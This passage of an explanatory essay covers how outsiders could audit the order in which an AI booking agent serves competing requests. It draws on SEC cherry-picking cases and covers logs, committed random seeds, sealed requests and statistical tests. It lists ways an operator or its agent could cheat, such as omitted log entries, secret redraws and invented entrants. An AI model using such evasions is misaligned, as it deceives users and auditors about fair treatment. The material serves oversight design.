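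In return, prosecutors agreed to drop all the cherry-picking fraud charges, as his lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb (2026) point out, so no jury ever ruled on them. In October, without admitting wrongdoing, he agreed to pay $3 million to settle the SEC's civil case, subject to court approval. He still faced a possible prison term of six to 12 months at that point, according to Kelly (2026) in *Former Western Asset Management star bond manager fined $3 million*.

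### A policy that nobody enforced

Western Asset agreed in June 2026 to pay a $100 million penalty without admitting the SEC's findings. The firm had a policy against late allocation, and its chief compliance officer warned staff in a 2018 training session that regulators were looking at time stamps. An email in August 2021 repeated the warning and cited three earlier SEC cases, according to InvestmentNews' *Western Asset agrees to $100M SEC penalty over cherry-picking scheme* (2026).

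The firm's software let managers name the clients before trading, and most managers did so or named them soon afterwards. But Leech could avoid this step by phoning his orders to brokers. MoFo's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for June 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC found that several people, including supervisory and compliance staff, knew about his late allocations, yet the firm took no reasonable steps to evaluate them. Staff may have found it hard to challenge the man in charge of the firm's investments.

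An AI operator can enforce its policy by programming its booking software to record the competing requests and the rule for choosing between them before making a booking. Then nobody can wait to see how a booking turns out before deciding who it was for. This works only if every booking, including the operator's own, goes through that software.

A smaller case shows that the pattern can be obvious once somebody counts the profitable trades in each account. DLA Piper's *SEC targets investment adviser cherry-picking in recent enforcement actions* (2025) describes Gregory Zandlo, an adviser who gave winning trades to himself, his family and his firm, and losing trades to 78 client accounts. In the favoured accounts, 91 per cent of trades were profitable, compared with 31 per cent in the clients' accounts. Zandlo and the firm settled for more than $250,000 in total, and the SEC barred him from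 the industry. He resembles an operator that puts itself ahead of its users, whereas Leech allegedly put some clients ahead of others.

Data analysis can also take years to detect unfair treatment. In another settled case, the SEC (2024) found that an adviser had cherry-picked trades from 2015 until about August 2022. The investigation began with the SEC's own data analysis.

### What an agent's log needs

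Suppose Ana and Ben ask for the clinic's last appointment one second apart, and the operator uses the illustrative rule with a two-second window. They draw lots, and Chloe's request arrives after the slot has gone. The log would need these entries:

| Field | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time of receipt | Ana 9:00:00, Ben 9:00:01 | Whether both fall within the window |
| Rival requests | Ana and Ben, none from the operator | Whether the agent left anyone out |
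| Rule applied | Version 3, draw lots | Whether this was the right clause |
| Random draw | One ticket each, Ben's drawn | Whether repeating the draw gives the same winner |
| Time of action | 9:00:02.3 | Whether the agent waited for the draw |
| Result | Ben booked for 4 p.m. | Whether the winner got the slot |

The agent has to write the first four entries before it books. Leech's brokers confirmed his trades throughout the day, but the firm had no records made at the time of the trades that showed which client each one was for.

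The operator also has to make a claim that an outsider can confirm or disprove from the log, and "Our agent is fair" is too vague for that. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and a test for deciding whether the claim holds, all before anyone checks. An operator could claim, for example, that its agent followed version 3 of the rule for every contested appointment in March. One clear breach would disprove this. Confirming it is harder, because the outsider needs evidence that the records cover every contested appointment. If records are missing, it may be impossible to tell whether the claim is true.

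A digital signature on the log shows that nobody has altered the entries since the operator signed them, but it doesn't show whether the operator left any out. In an experiment Zhao cites, a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of the 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

Users can keep part of the outside record themselves. The operator's entry point could send back a signed receipt with a time and serial number as soon as a request arrives. If Ben holds receipt 4,813 and the log skips from 4,812 to 4,814, he can prove an entry is missing.

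The clinic could keep another part of the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent contacts should sign a receipt for what it received and publish that receipt in encrypted form. The clinic's receipt would confirm when the agent booked and for whom, but not that Ben had asked as well. If the agent dropped Ben's request without contacting the clinic, the clinic would issue no receipt for it. Figuera acknowledges this gap, and also that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

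The law may not force operators to keep such a log. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products, but an ordinary booking agent may not count as high-risk. Zhao adds that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Fixing the random draw beforehand

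A log entry that shows Ana winning a draw doesn't prove that the operator drew only once. If the operator secretly draws up to five times and stops as soon as she wins, her chance of beating Ben rises from 50 per cent to about 97 per cent.

The operator can rule this out by committing itself to the random number in advance:

1. Before any requests arrive, the operator picks a long random number, called a seed, and publishes its hash. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from the seed but nobody can feasibly work backwards from.
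2. When the window closes, a published formula combines the seed with the draw's serial number and the list of entrants to pick the winner.
3. Afterwards, the operator reveals the seed. Anyone with the list can check that the seed matches the hash and repeat the draw.

If the operator swapped the seed for one that favoured Ana, the hash wouldn't match. The operator can use one seed for a whole day, because each draw has its own serial number.

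The operator still knows the seed, so it can work out in advance who will win. If Ben is about to win, it could add an invented user to the list and see whether that changes the result. To prevent this, it should publish a hash of the list when the window closes and then mix in a random number that nobody could have known earlier. Public services issue such numbers at regular intervals, though waiting for the next one delays the booking. Failing to reveal the seed should count as a breach, because otherwise the operator could hide an awkward draw by claiming to have lost the seed.

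### Hiding requests until the order is fixed

Committing to a seed protects the draw, but the operator could still read Ana's request and buy the room before the draw. Sealing the requests would prevent this. Ana's app encrypts her request, so the entry point can detect only that something has arrived. The system gives every sealed request in the window a random rank before opening any of them. If two are for the same room, the one with the better rank goes first. The operator's own requests must also be sealed, and they still go last when they compete with a user's.

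Ranking all the requests removes the need to know in advance which ones conflict. This works for a lottery, but urgent needs can only come first if the system adjusts the ranks after opening the requests.

An independent company or the user's own device should hold the key until the ranks are fixed, because an operator with the key could read requests early. If users' devices hold the keys, though, Ben could seal requests for ten restaurants and open only the ones with good ranks. The operator could deter this by charging for unopened requests.

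Sealing also fits poorly with how people use AI agents. Ana may choose a hotel only after a long conversation, and the operator's servers normally process every message. By the time her app seals the final request, the operator may already know what she wants. The operator can also exploit what the requests reveal once it opens them, so the ban on misusing requests is still necessary.

### Counting who comes first

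Even a verified draw doesn't show that every user's request reached the draw in time. An outsider can look for hidden favouritism by counting results over many draws.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and a fourth user, Dev, enter 200 draws with one ticket each. Ana should come first about 50 times. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves that number, is √(200 × ¼ × ¾), or about 6.1. If she comes first 68 times, that is 18 more than expected, or 2.9 standard deviations. In fair draws, she would come first at least that often only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

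Ana's 68 wins in 200 draws are strong evidence of unfairness if the outsider already had a reason to suspect that the operator favoured her, perhaps because she works for it. They are weaker evidence if the outsider noticed her only because she had won most often. Any of the four could have stood out, so the relevant probability is the higher one that at least one of them would win 68 or more fair draws, which is about 1 per cent. An operator with a thousand such groups should expect about 11 of them to contain somebody with that many wins, even if every draw is fair. The best response is to count Ana's wins again over the next 200 draws.

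The test can also miss real favouritism. If Ana's chance is 30 per cent instead of 25, she will win about 60 of 200 draws, which is well within the range of luck. Detecting a bias of that size reliably takes about 600 draws.

Few users will compete with the same people that often, so most tests would compare groups, such as premium and free subscribers. The odds can vary between draws, for example if people who lose get extra tickets, because the expected number of wins is the sum of each person's actual chances in the draws they entered.

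### Equal turns and unequal stakes

An agent can pass this test and still favour Ana by putting her first when going first is worth the most. Suppose going first is worth $200 in 20 of the 200 draws and $5 in the other 180, and the agent puts Ana first in 14 of the $200 draws and 36 of the $5 draws.

| | Fair average for each user | Ana | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times first, $200 draws | 5 | 14 | 2 |
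| Times first, $5 draws | 45 | 36 | 48 |
| Total times first | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total gain | $1,225 | $2,980 | $640 |

Ana comes first exactly as often as she should, but she gains more than four times as much as the others. This is easy to detect by testing gains. If the draws were fair, the standard deviation of her total gain would be about $388, so her actual total is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. This is why the SEC measured how much money Leech's allocations made instead of counting how many trades each portfolio received.

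The outsider has to decide how to measure the stakes before looking at who won. Otherwise, they can easily find a measure that makes almost any user look favoured. For hotel rooms, the difference in price works if the operator saved the prices before the first booking. For appointments, the number of extra days the loser waited is a reasonable measure, though it doesn't account for how much each patient needed to be seen.

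A large gap doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Ana may have asked earlier, or accepted hotels that the others refused. The log should show who had an equal claim to the same thing, so that an outsider can compare her only with them.

### Which rules are easiest to check

The ordering rules differ in the evidence they require and in how an operator might get around them.

| Rule | What an outsider needs | How an operator could cheat |
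|---|---|---|
| Operator goes last | All purchases by the operator and related companies | Buy through a company the log doesn't cover |
| Order of arrival | Numbered receipts held by users | Delay a request before numbering it |
| One shared price | The seller's bills and each user's payment | Add its own expensive room to the pool |
| Lottery | The committed seed and the list of entrants | Enter invented users |
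| Turns | Each user's past turns and what they got | Use up a user's turn on something worthless |
| Need | Evidence of each user's situation | Accept weaker evidence from favoured users |
| Highest bid | All the bids, including losing ones | Invent a losing bid to raise the price |
| Separate agents | A record of what each copy could read | Pass information outside the recorded channels |

The rule that the operator goes last is among the easiest to check, because one purchase at the wrong time proves a breach. Order of arrival is nearly as easy to check if users have receipts. Checking a shared price takes little more than arithmetic. A lottery is almost impossible to check from a single result, but it becomes one of the easiest rules to check once the operator commits to the seed.

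An auction needs more care. If Chloe wins the appointment with a bid of $60 and owes only the second-highest bid, an operator that keeps the money could falsely claim that somebody bid $59. Signed receipts for every bid would make this harder, but the operator could still bid through its own account.

Need is the hardest criterion to check, because two honest people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whose case is more urgent. A weighted sum of utilities is hard to check for the same reason if the model estimates the utilities itself. If the log contains the estimates, an outsider can repeat the calculation but can't easily tell whether the estimates were right. An operator that lets urgent cases go first should therefore log each user's answers and the evidence for them.

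### What the log gives away

A log that lets outsiders check the clinic's appointments also records who wanted to see a doctor. If need sets the order, the log may also contain their symptoms or travel plans. It could even help a dishonest operator get in ahead of other people, because it shows what each of them wants.

Publishing only hashes of the entries isn't enough to protect users. Someone who suspects that Ana asked for a Tuesday appointment can hash that guess and see whether it matches, unless the operator adds a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Figuera's design encrypts the receipts so that only the agent's owner can read them. In the clinic case, Ana should be able to read her own entry, but to check the order, she also needs to know when Ben asked.

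Someone independent therefore has to see both entries. An auditor could do this without learning the users' names or why they want a doctor, since checking a lottery requires only the times, the tickets and a code for each user. Zhao recommends that whoever keeps the second record store only the fields needed for the test, and limit who can see them and how long they are kept.

Statistical tests are harder to reconcile with privacy, because the auditor has to recognise the same user across hundreds of draws. Even without a name, a long list of someone's bookings can reveal who they are. The operator could reduce the risk by deleting the wording of each request once the deadline for complaints has passed and keeping only the codes, stakes and results after that. Comparing groups instead of individuals would reduce it further, because the auditor would need to know only each user's group, but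 it could miss favouritism towards one person.
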